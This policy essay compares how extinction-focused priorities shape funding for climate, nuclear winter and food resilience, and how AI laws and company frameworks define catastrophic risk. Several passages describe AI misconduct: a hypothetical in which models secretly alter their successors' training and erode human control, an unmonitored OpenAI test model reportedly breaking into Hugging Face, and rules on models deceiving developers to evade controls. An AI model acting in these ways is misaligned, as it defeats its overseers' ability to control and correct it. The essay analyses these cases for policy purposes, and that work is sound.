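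The world spends about 3,000 times as much on climate change as on factory farming. If each doubling of spending on a problem does a fixed amount of good, doubling climate spending would have to do about 3,000 times as much good as doubling factory farming spending for the next dollar to be equally useful. But much of the $1.265 trillion spent on climate change is investment in things like solar farms and electric cars, while donors usually fund other work, such as advocacy or research. If we count only climate philanthropy, the ratio falls to between 12 and 24. Climate work also has an unusually clear measure of success and a good record. For example, German subsidies helped cut the cost of solar modules by 92% between 2000 and 2020. The argument from neglect is sound, but using total climate spending greatly overstates its strength.

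These figures don't measure how much work and money the extinction-first ranking has diverted from climate change, because nobody observes what the same people would otherwise have done. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the careers and donations of similar people who did and did not come across the ranking. A young person might also avoid climate work because of timing. Johannes Ackva, who makes climate grants, told 80,000 Hours that the next 10 to 15 years could determine much of the path of emissions, before someone starting out now reaches their most productive years.

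The $200 million a year that Balwit attributed to longtermist causes is a rough upper limit on the money that extinction rankings could have diverted from climate change. If all of it had gone to the climate instead, climate philanthropy would have been 2–4% larger and total climate spending 0.016% larger. The effect on emissions could have been greater than that last figure suggests. 80,000 Hours thinks a well-chosen $10 donation can prevent more carbon dioxide than the 2 to 10 tonnes a person saves by halving their own emissions for a year. At 10 tonnes per $10, $200 million would prevent 200 million tonnes a year, or about 0.5% of the world's emissions.

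## Extinction rankings and attention to nuclear war and food supply

Nuclear war is a harder case for the extinction-first ranking than climate change, because it could kill billions of people within two years but would probably leave survivors. The superforecasters' 2022 estimates imply at least 37 million expected deaths from nuclear weapons by 2100. That is close to the 44 million for AI, but they thought AI was five times as likely to cause extinction.

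### From burning cities to failed harvests

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Bombing cities would start enormous fires, and the hottest could carry soot into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower air, but soot in the stratosphere can stay for years. Sunlight heats it there, which lifts it higher and helps it spread around the world. Less light would reach the ground, temperatures would drop, and the summer monsoons would weaken. Crops would ripen late or die of cold.

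Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 behaved in this way and stayed up for months. But those fires produced at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, and the smallest war that Lili Xia and colleagues modelled in 2022 produces 250 times as much.

Xia and colleagues combined climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food each country would have in the second year after each of six hypothetical nuclear wars. The first five are between India and Pakistan. The last is between Russia and the United States with its allies, and includes attacks on China. The table compares the food supply with that of 2010, when the countries in the study had 6.7 billion people.

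| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used on cities | Size of each (kilotons) | Killed directly | Change in world food supply | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
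| 150 | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The largest war cools the world's farmland by up to 14.8°C. During the last ice age, the planet as a whole was about 5°C colder than today. Three to four years after that war, crops yield about a tenth of their normal calories.

The last two columns depend on what people do as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assume that people eat all stored food in the first year, international food trade stops, and half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people. Each country then gives 1,911 calories a day to as many people as it can and nothing to everyone else, which keeps deaths as low as possible without trade.

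The results depend heavily on the assumption about trade. In the second row, the world has only 6% less food, but 14% of people have none. In the first row, the redirected grain leaves the world with more food than in 2010, yet 255 million people still starve. Stopping trade would leave about 5% of people without food even after normal harvests. If countries instead shared food evenly, gave people all the grain now fed to animals and wasted nothing, there would be enough for everyone after every war in the table except the last.

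The worst hunger after a nuclear war may occur in countries that did not fight. In a modelled war between India and Pakistan that produces 27 million tonnes of soot, the food supply falls by 81% in Russia and 60% in China but rises by 3% in India and 22% in Pakistan. These figures exclude direct damage from the bombs. The model also leaves out new foods and hardier crops, which would save lives, and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which would cause more deaths.

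After the largest war, about a billion of the 6.7 billion people would be left. Rodriguez told Wiblin and Harris that people in places like New Zealand could still fish, eat seaweed and grow potatoes. Brian Toon, one of Xia's co-authors, is less reassuring. He thinks that environmental damage and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many people as the explosions, a toll "approaching the population of the planet", according to the abstract of his Stanford lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). Lay (2026) reports in *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI threaten end of humanity* that a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* has also named nuclear conflict as a possible cause of extinction by 2100. That finding is compatible with the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074%, since the commission called extinction possible, not likely.

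### The dispute over soot

These famines would all be less severe if the soot never reached the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about how much of it would. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, reports that estimates of how well modern cities burn range from levels that would make nuclear winter impossible to levels that would guarantee it.

Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expect much milder effects than the group around Alan Robock, another of Xia's co-authors. They say Robock's group makes overly pessimistic assumptions. Robock's group objects that other scientists can't check the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are not easily available. Both complaints seem fair. A small number of researchers have produced most of the work on nuclear winter, and many of their papers start from the same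 climate simulations. A new paper on famine or the oceans therefore usually adds little evidence about the soot itself.

*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested from the National Academies, contains no new modelling and leaves out radioactive fallout, but it identifies where the estimates are weakest. Scientists are unsure how much burnable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns compared with standing buildings, and how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. Fires also have to merge into a firestorm to send smoke very high, and existing models are poor at predicting whether they will. Uncertainty accumulates at every step, from the choice of targets to the effect on harvests.

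The committee also thought that many earlier studies had assumed unrealistically large wars. Its own scenarios use 2,000, 400, 150 or just one warhead, and it thought a country was more likely to fire about half its arsenal than all of it. Xia's largest war uses 4,400 weapons. If soot decreased in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, more than in the war that leaves 2.5 billion people without food. However, the number of warheads is a poor guide to the amount of soot. In Xia's own scenarios, 500 weapons produce nearly a third as much as 4,400, and a war fought mainly against military targets outside cities could produce far less. Arsenals could also grow. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, as reported in UN News' *‘Nuclear weapons do not make us safer’* (2026).

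To narrow the range, the committee wants different research groups to run their models on the same scenarios, as climate scientists do for global warming. In February 2026 Jehn reported that no such project existed for nuclear winter. The committee also advised researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. That would give a better picture of a typical nuclear war, but the extreme cases account for most of the expected deaths. Even if a full-scale war had only a 20% chance of producing 150 million tonnes of soot, the expected number of famine deaths from it would be over a billion.

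The United Nations is conducting its own study of the effects of nuclear war, its first since 1988. The General Assembly set up a panel in December 2024, over the objections of some nuclear-armed states, and the Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists to it. Their remit includes fallout, public health and the world economy as well as the climate. The panel was still working in November 2026, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a collection of papers from Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament. The panel's final report is due in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*.

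A nuclear war could also cause hunger without a nuclear winter. ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, estimates that a war between the United States and Russia could destroy 3% of the world's industry directly and reduce industrial output by 25% once supply chains failed. Farmers far from the fighting would then struggle to get fertiliser and pesticides. So even someone who agrees with Los Alamos about the soot has a reason to prepare for food shortages after a nuclear war.

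### Growing food with little sunlight

ALLFED studies resilient foods, some of which need no sunlight. Certain bacteria can live on natural gas or hydrogen in industrial tanks and make protein that people can eat. Seaweed needs light, but the sea would cool less than the land, and seaweed could feed people and livestock. Farmers could also plant cold-tolerant crops in places that are now too warm to need them.

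ALLFED's simulations suggest that moving crops in this way could roughly double world food production in the worst years of a severe nuclear winter. That could save billions of lives, but it would not be enough by itself, because if production had fallen to a tenth of its normal level, doubling it would only bring it to a fifth.

The simplest measure is to give people the grain now fed to animals, and it has a precedent. After the eruption of Tambora in 1815 brought a "year without a summer", farmers in New England sold livestock they could no longer feed, and people ate fish they had thought unpalatable. Redirecting grain would help a great deal after one of the smaller nuclear wars, but little grain would be left to redirect after the largest.

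Rivers and colleagues (2024), whose work Jehn summarises, give the most hopeful estimate of what all these measures could do together. They find that many of the famine deaths, and potentially all of them, are preventable if trade continues and countries adapt quickly on a large scale. This doesn't contradict Xia's estimate of 5.3 billion deaths, which assumes almost no cooperation or adaptation. Neither is a forecast, and Jehn notes that nobody has worked out what would make one outcome more likely than the other.

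Jehn's research on trade suggests that even a small nuclear war would severely disrupt it. Governments have restricted food exports in much milder crises, such as the rise in rice prices in 2007–2008, and there are no clear plans for keeping trade going after a nuclear war. People in poor countries could have inadequate diets even if the world produced enough food. Jehn also cites an estimate that the world's stored food would last only about nine months.

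Most of the evidence for resilient foods comes from models. Single-cell protein is the furthest along, as companies already produce it. AgFunder's *Agrifoodtech funding by the numbers* reports that Unibio plans to build the world's largest plant for making it. But crop models are not designed for the dim light of a nuclear winter. Early in 2026, researchers at Pennsylvania State University and ALLFED were growing plants under such conditions in indoor chambers. Jehn expects these trials to provide only a first data point and would like small field trials next. Until then, nobody can be confident that relocated crops would yield as much as the simulations predict.

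Much of this research comes from people connected with ALLFED, which has an interest in resilient foods looking promising. Jehn wrote his overview for the UN panel with extensive help from ALLFED's team. He is still candid about the gaps, and thinks cooperation and distribution would be harder than growing enough food.

### MacArthur's withdrawal

The most obvious place to check whether extinction rankings drew money away from nuclear risk is the exit of the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest donors. The foundation says in *Nuclear Challenges* that it gave $460 million to nuclear security over three decades and a further $100 million between 2015 and 2020. It then spent $30 million on a closing programme and made its last grants in 2022.

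The MacArthur Foundation's stated reasons for ending its nuclear programme had nothing to do with extinction. The programme was one of several "big bets" that the foundation had always meant to be temporary. According to Politico (2021), an assessment had also found no "line of sight" to the main goal of ending the production of new material for bombs. Grantees in the nuclear field had more trouble than those in MacArthur's other programmes because few other donors supported their work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding*.

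Total philanthropic funding for nuclear issues rose from $46 million in 2016 to $84 million in 2018, then fell to $27 million in 2021, according to figures quoted in the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*. The most recent figures may be incomplete, but they suggest that MacArthur's departure made an existing decline worse.

Some of the new money came from donors interested in the long-term future. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, June 2022) estimated that MacArthur's exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year after counting new funders such as Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors on reducing existential risk. The programme MacArthur was closing had spent about $10 million a year, so the new funders may have replaced about half of that, though not all of them were longtermists.

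Food resilience receives less money than either nuclear risk or AI risk. Denkenberger and colleagues counted a total of under $1 million for resilient foods, while AI risk received $10–50 million a year around 2020 to 2022.

### ALLFED's finances

ALLFED's funding is the clearest evidence for the view that extinction rankings draw money away from work on mass catastrophes. For years, most of it came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk. At the end of 2024, ALLFED learned that it would receive far less because the fund was shifting its priorities towards AI safety. In *ALLFED emergency appeal*, Denkenberger asked for $800,000 to avoid halving the organisation's budget. ALLFED reduced its staff in June 2025 and had halved its budget by November.

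Denkenberger didn't object to AI safety getting more money overall. He wrote that ALLFED needed less than 1% of what effective altruists were giving to AI safety, and that with funding levels so different, the next dollar could do about as much good on food as on AI safety. He also pointed out that AI could make other catastrophes more likely.

Open Philanthropy has never funded ALLFED. Its teams discussed ALLFED's appeal and said it was not a fit, but gave no direct reason. Yet the foundation had adopted the dual focus that Beckstead defended in 2015, which covers both extinction and catastrophes that humanity survives, including nuclear wars. A funder can therefore reject the extinction-first ranking in principle and still decline to fund preparations for feeding survivors.

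It is also unclear how much the Survival and Flourishing Fund's decision to move money towards AI was due to a belief that extinction is uniquely bad. The fund may have been responding to faster progress in AI or to neglect of the risk from it. Someone who counted only the deaths of living people but shared Ord's estimate of that risk could have made the same choice.

The opposite view is that without concern about existential risk, there would have been hardly any money to move. Denkenberger and Ray Taylor founded ALLFED in 2017 because no other organisation was working on food for a catastrophe of that size, and ALLFED says it is still the only one devoted to the problem. A review of research on existential and global catastrophic risk found that four of the field's ten most prolific authors were associated with ALLFED. This is strong evidence that concern about existential risk created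 most of the field of food resilience, at least for disasters on this scale.

Extinction rankings can't explain why nuclear winter research declined, because the decline started before effective altruism existed. The research began in the early 1980s and lost some of its funding later that decade and in the 1990s. Interest fell further after the Soviet Union dissolved. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable*, a summary of work by James Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper at Johns Hopkins University, describes a collapse in the US government's interest since the 1980s. Jehn credits several studies funded by philanthropists with reviving the subject, since they supplied modern climate simulations that other researchers could use.

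Both views are partly right about food resilience. People worried about humanity's survival created a small field, but it depended so heavily on one donor that it shrank when that donor's priorities changed. A charity that relies on one donor can lose its funding even if that donor still cares about nuclear war.

Donors who care only about living people also had a reason to step in. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance of full-scale nuclear war each year, and a 20% chance that such a war would cause a famine that kills 5 billion people. The expected number of famine deaths is then

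0.5% × 20% × 5 billion = 5 million a year.

At $4,000 per life, the $800,000 that ALLFED requested could save 200 people if spent on malaria nets. To save as many, ALLFED's research would have to reduce expected famine deaths in a single year by 0.004%. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and research on seaweed saves no one unless governments or companies are ready to grow it. But the case for funding the research doesn't depend on the far future, so global health donors and governments could have paid for it without ranking extinction first.

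## Extinction and mass-harm thresholds in AI safety

AI safety covers both extinction and mass deaths, so a donor who moves money from food to AI safety hasn't necessarily put extinction first. Some people in the field mainly want to stop AI from wiping out humanity or taking permanent control. Several laws and company policies instead set a threshold of deaths or financial damage. In California, the threshold for deaths is more than 50 people.

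Beckstead allowed that AI, unlike other dangers, might be about as likely to kill everyone as to leave survivors, because a superintelligence could hunt down any survivors. He still thought it arguable that people misusing AI were more likely to cause a catastrophe than a system with the wrong aims was to cause extinction.

### Warnings about extinction and loss of control

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

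The statement lists extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. These are odd comparisons for anyone who ranks extinction first, since humanity would probably survive either. Because the statement doesn't rank extinction from AI above them, someone who counts only the deaths of living people could sign it too. By the superforecasters' figures, AI and nuclear weapons even have similar expected death tolls.

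The Statement on Superintelligence, published by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing AI that can outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. The statement lists extinction among its concerns, along with disempowerment and the loss of freedom and control, so a future in which everyone survived but had no say would also count as a disaster. Because the ban applies to a type of system, a regulator wouldn't have to predict how many people a system might kill.

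In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposes a rule that doesn't depend on deaths. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants laws to include "speed limits" that prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors. But he considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

### Thresholds in late 2026

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring "more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property loss or damage. An earlier draft set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

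The harm also has to come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

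Under SB 53, evading control counts as a catastrophic risk only if it could lead to enough casualties or damage, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists it as if it were a catastrophic risk by itself.

New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The original bill had a stricter causal test, which required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports.

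OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the law, and uses California's figures there. The company's own rules, in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), set a much higher threshold of thousands of deaths. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was replacing these rules, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that it was still applying them on 1 September.

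Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and declines to adopt a statutory definition. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets thresholds by what a model can do. The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, covers four kinds of "systemic risk": weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

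| Rules | Harm that counts | Required link between the AI and the harm |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Death of or serious injury to "more than 50 people", or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | A foreseeable and material risk that the model will "materially contribute", in a single incident of a listed kind |
| OpenAI's legal framework | Includes "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property damage or losses | The model would "materially contribute", in a single incident |
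| OpenAI's own framework | "Death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | A plausible causal path, to an outcome that people could not achieve with the tools of 2021 |
| Anthropic's policy | No number; harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Depends on the danger, for example significant help with a weapon, or sabotage by the AI |
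| Google DeepMind's framework | "Severe harm" | The model has a capability that could lead to such harm without safeguards |
| EU code of practice | No number of deaths; significant effects on health, safety, security, rights or society | The risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models |

"Catastrophic" has a very different meaning here than in most research on global risks. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people, which is 16 million times California's threshold.

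A low threshold determines which risks a company has to assess, not how to rank them, so it doesn't necessarily favour small disasters over large ones. But the causal test can have that effect. Suppose one model adds a 1% chance of a chemical attack that kills 200 people, and another adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills everyone. The expected deaths are 2 for the first model and 80,000 for the second. California's law fairly clearly covers the chemical attack, but the second model's developer could argue that such a small chance isn't "material".

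The consequences of crossing a threshold also differ. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they plan to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and then follow those plans. OpenAI's own rules are stricter on paper. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must stop developing it until it has specified good enough safeguards.

Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model crosses one of its thresholds make a strong argument that the model is safe, but it says it can't commit to following all its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's original 2023 policy did commit it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

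### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases show what these definitions include: an AI-assisted attack that kills 200 people, an engineered pandemic that kills millions, and a gradual loss of human control over AI in which nobody dies at first.

| Rules or statement | Attack kills 200 | Pandemic kills millions | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | No | Only if it could lead to extinction | Only if it could lead to extinction |
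| 2025 statement | No, unless superintelligence is involved | No, unless superintelligence is involved | Yes, if superintelligence is involved |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Yes, if the attack is of a listed kind | Yes, if the model gave expert-level help | Only if it could cause a large enough single incident |
| OpenAI's own framework | No, unless the damage is enormous | Yes | Partly, through its rules on self-improvement |
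| Anthropic's policy | Probably not | Yes | Yes, if the AI commits sabotage |
| Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code | Depends on how severe the harm has to be | Yes | Yes, if people can't control a particular model |

Whether California's definition covers the attack depends on the method. The definition applies if the model gave expert-level help with a nerve agent, but not if somebody used the model to plan a bombing with ordinary explosives, even if 200 people died and the plan would have failed without AI. For cyberattacks, coverage depends on how closely a human supervised the AI. The definition would cover an AI that shut down hospitals with no meaningful supervision, but it might not cover the same attack if a human hacker directed the AI at every step.

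An attack that kills two hundred people falls short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's thresholds apply to what a model could do, not just to what somebody has done with it. A model that helps a novice make a known biological weapon reaches the "High" level even if the first person to use it kills nobody. The attack could therefore reveal a capability that OpenAI's rules cover.

A pandemic is the easiest case for rules based on harm. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons covers events with consequences at least as bad as COVID-19's, and OpenAI's "Critical" level describes attacks that could kill millions. The causal conditions still matter, because California excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form elsewhere, and OpenAI considers only harm that people couldn't have caused with the tools of 2021.

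A pandemic that killed 10 million people would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive. Someone who ranks extinction first would worry about it mostly because the same AI model might help design something worse, or because humanity might not fully recover. The extinction statements are therefore a poor guide to this case, although nearly everyone would want to prevent such a pandemic.

Suppose an AI company lets its models do most of its research, and the models secretly change how the company trains their successors. Governments and businesses then hand more and more decisions to these systems. Years later, people find that they can't take back control of those decisions. Nobody has died, and there was no single incident in which people lost control.

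California's definition probably wouldn't cover this unless the company could foresee a later disaster that killed or injured more than 50 people or destroyed $1 billion of property. The state's incident-reporting rules are somewhat broader. Developers must report a loss of control that injures even one person. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if no one is hurt, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic risk" again refers to casualties or damage above the threshold.

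Anthropic's policy does better, with a threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For now, the company is mainly concerned that models it and its competitors use internally might manipulate how developers train later systems or the evidence used to judge their safety. The threshold covers the secret changes in the example but not necessarily what followed. If people willingly handed over their decisions because AI could make them faster and more cheaply, there might be no sabotage to detect.

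The EU's loss-of-control category has a similar limit. OpenAI, whose legal framework follows the same categories, describes loss of control as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". That description would not cover a society that could shut down every individual model but depended on AI so heavily that it never would.

### Why the rules use measurable harm

Companies and courts have to be able to work out what a law requires. California's legislators wanted "standardized, and objective reporting", and SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk would be hard to enforce if each company could define the term for itself. A threshold of 50 casualties also requires no view about future generations or about how bad it would be for humanity to lose its potential, so people who disagree about those questions can still agree that a company should try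 not to help kill 50 people.

Companies have practical reasons too. OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a danger closely include that tests can measure the relevant capability and that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of control might meet the second, since it could be irreversible, but no established test measures a society's dependence on AI. Companies' choices also influence the law. GovAI reports that their frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act.

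Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment, and it thinks independent bodies should probably judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Until that happens, a company that uses the plain meaning of "catastrophic" instead of a precise definition has more freedom to decide that its own products aren't catastrophic.

Death-toll thresholds are hard to apply because nobody can test whether a new model would contribute to 40 deaths or 4,000. Testers instead measure whether it can, for example, find security flaws or guide a novice through laboratory work, and then someone has to judge what people might do with that ability. OpenAI describes its tests as "proxies" and notes that some can rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it.

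The same method can work for dangers that need not kill anyone. OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement is reached when AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. If progress had been multiplying effective computing power by 9 each year, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81 a year. Both companies can check for such changes without counting victims. The pace of research is only a proxy for loss of control, as a test of laboratory skills is for a pandemic.

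### Losses of control that kill nobody

The main objection to thresholds based on deaths or damage is that they can miss the outcomes that matter most. If AI permanently took control of humanity's future, this could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody. Suppose a model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a takeover. If 10¹⁴ people are still to come and the takeover would be as bad as extinction, the expected loss is equivalent to a billion lives, even though the expected number of deaths is zero.

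This objection doesn't depend on giving future generations that much weight. Eight billion living people would also lose their say over how they live, perhaps for good, and most would presumably object. A rule that counts only deaths, injuries and property damage leaves out both this interest and the interests of people not yet born.

The objection is harder to turn into law. Almost any widely used model could add a little to people's dependence on AI, so a ban on materially contributing to a gradual loss of control might cover all of them or none. If a thousand companies each automate a few decisions, perhaps no single model has made a material difference. Rules for individual models seem better suited to deception, sabotage and automated research, where someone can at least look for evidence inside one company.

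Companies do sometimes act on such evidence before anyone gets hurt. In 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Constantin, OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring for its most capable training runs, although this takes about 20% more computing power, and paused some training for about two weeks.

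OpenAI's next model, Astra, was the first that the company placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. These decisions are good evidence that a threshold can trigger precautions before any harm occurs. They are weaker evidence that companies will keep to such a threshold when it becomes expensive, because OpenAI made them under its own rules, which it was already rewriting.

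### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

Some critics have the opposite worry, that warnings about extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does, for example through discrimination and misinformation. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online experiments in the United States and Britain, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They were then asked how much various risks worried them.

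Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe. This fits Coleman and colleagues' finding that Americans ranked preventing extinction below issues like healthcare and poverty.

The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that more concern about extinction leaves less for everything else. They are weaker evidence about the effect of reading stories about extinction for years, and they didn't test effects on budgets or legislation. Money and parliamentary time are limited even if worry isn't, so a funder can care about famine as much as ever and still cut its grants for preventing it, as may have happened to ALLFED.

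SB 53 gives some support to both sides. Its legislators listed loss of control among the dangers they had in mind, but their definition covers a chemical attack with 51 victims, so concern about the most extreme risks did not stop them from addressing much smaller ones. However, the definition leaves out discrimination, and it would cover misinformation only in unusual cases, such as a fraud that an AI carried out by itself and that cost victims more than $1 billion.

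## Existential and global catastrophic risk in government institutions

SB 53 covers one technology, but governments also plan for disasters of every kind, from floods to nuclear war. The wording of those plans partly determines which disasters officials have to prepare for. The United States has written both "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" into law, while Britain scores disasters on a scale whose top category is "catastrophic". At the United Nations and in China, the strongest language appears in non-binding texts.

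### The American Act of 2022

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a large defence bill. The act's definitions, now in the U.S. Code, describe existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale".

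Neither definition includes a number of deaths. The first is much narrower than Bostrom's or Ord's because it excludes every permanent loss that people survive, such as a world dictatorship that lasted for ever or a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilt. Under the Act, both would presumably count as global catastrophes, along with a pandemic that set civilisation back ten years. The Act therefore has no term to distinguish a permanent collapse from a temporary one, although the long-run weight of a mass catastrophe depends mainly on whether the collapse is permanent.

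A third definition, of "global catastrophic and existential threats", lists pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and emerging technologies among its examples. It also covers threats that could cause "systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure". Read literally, that wording might include a long blackout in one country.

An earlier Senate bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also mentioned events that "destroy" civilisation. The final Act dropped the word, which probably changed little, since destroying civilisation is one way of harming it. Congress made a bigger change to who does the work. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill would have created a committee of government agencies and required the President to develop a strategy. The final Act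 gave the assessment to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, who must coordinate with officials from the Pentagon, NASA and more than a dozen other parts of the government.

They had a year to report to Congress, and must then report every ten years. The Act also requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a "catastrophic incident", and an exercise to test it. Such an incident can be purely national, so these practical duties apply to events far smaller than a global catastrophe, and the Act adds no further duty for extinction.

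### The RAND assessment

The Department of Homeland Security asked RAND, a research institute that runs an analysis centre for the department, for an assessment. Van Abel, Yonekura and colleagues (2024) produced one that looks 30 years ahead. It came out at the end of October 2024, some ten months after the deadline for the report to Congress. Pielke (2024) discussed it about two weeks later in *Global Existential Risks*.

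RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) covers six dangers: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, rapid climate change, supervolcanoes, and asteroid or comet impacts. It concludes that global catastrophic risk has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. It also discusses differing interpretations of human extinction and the role of civilisational collapse, so the researchers considered a problem that the Act's definitions do not address.

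This gave Congress an official account of dangers that no single agency is responsible for. But the Act sets no target for reducing any of them, and the next report isn't due until December 2033. Ten years may be a reasonable interval between reports on supervolcanoes, but it is far too long for AI. OpenAI placed a model at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity less than two years after the RAND assessment appeared. The assessment is the clearest public result of the Act so far.

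### Britain's risk register

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. It covers 87 risks, with scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact. The government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials estimate the chance of an accident or natural disaster over the next five years, and of an attack over the next two.

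A short assessment period makes rare disasters look negligible. A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year has a 0.5% chance of happening over five years, which puts it in the second-lowest of the five likelihood bands. Over the 30 years that RAND considered, the chance is about 3%, and over a century it is nearly 10%.

Each entry describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out "highly unlikely extremes". According to an older description of the method, released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), a risk generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year to be included. Attacks could also qualify if somebody had the intent and ability to carry them out and the country was vulnerable.

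If we spread the superforecasters' 2022 estimates of extinction by 2100 evenly over the years, extinction from AI has a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000 and would meet such a cut-off. Extinction from nuclear weapons, at 1 in 105,000, would narrowly miss it, and extinction from engineered pathogens, at 1 in 780,000, would fall far short. The register can still include milder nuclear wars and pandemics, but it leaves out the extinction-level versions, which matter most to somebody who ranks extinction first.

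Planners have good reason to leave out the extremes, because a country that prepared only for the worst imaginable version of every disaster would waste a lot of money. But planning for a single scenario can also leave a country badly prepared. Before 2023, the UK government's National Risk Register based its pandemic scenario on an illness like influenza. According to the *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), officials responded to COVID-19 partly by considering several scenarios for the same risk.

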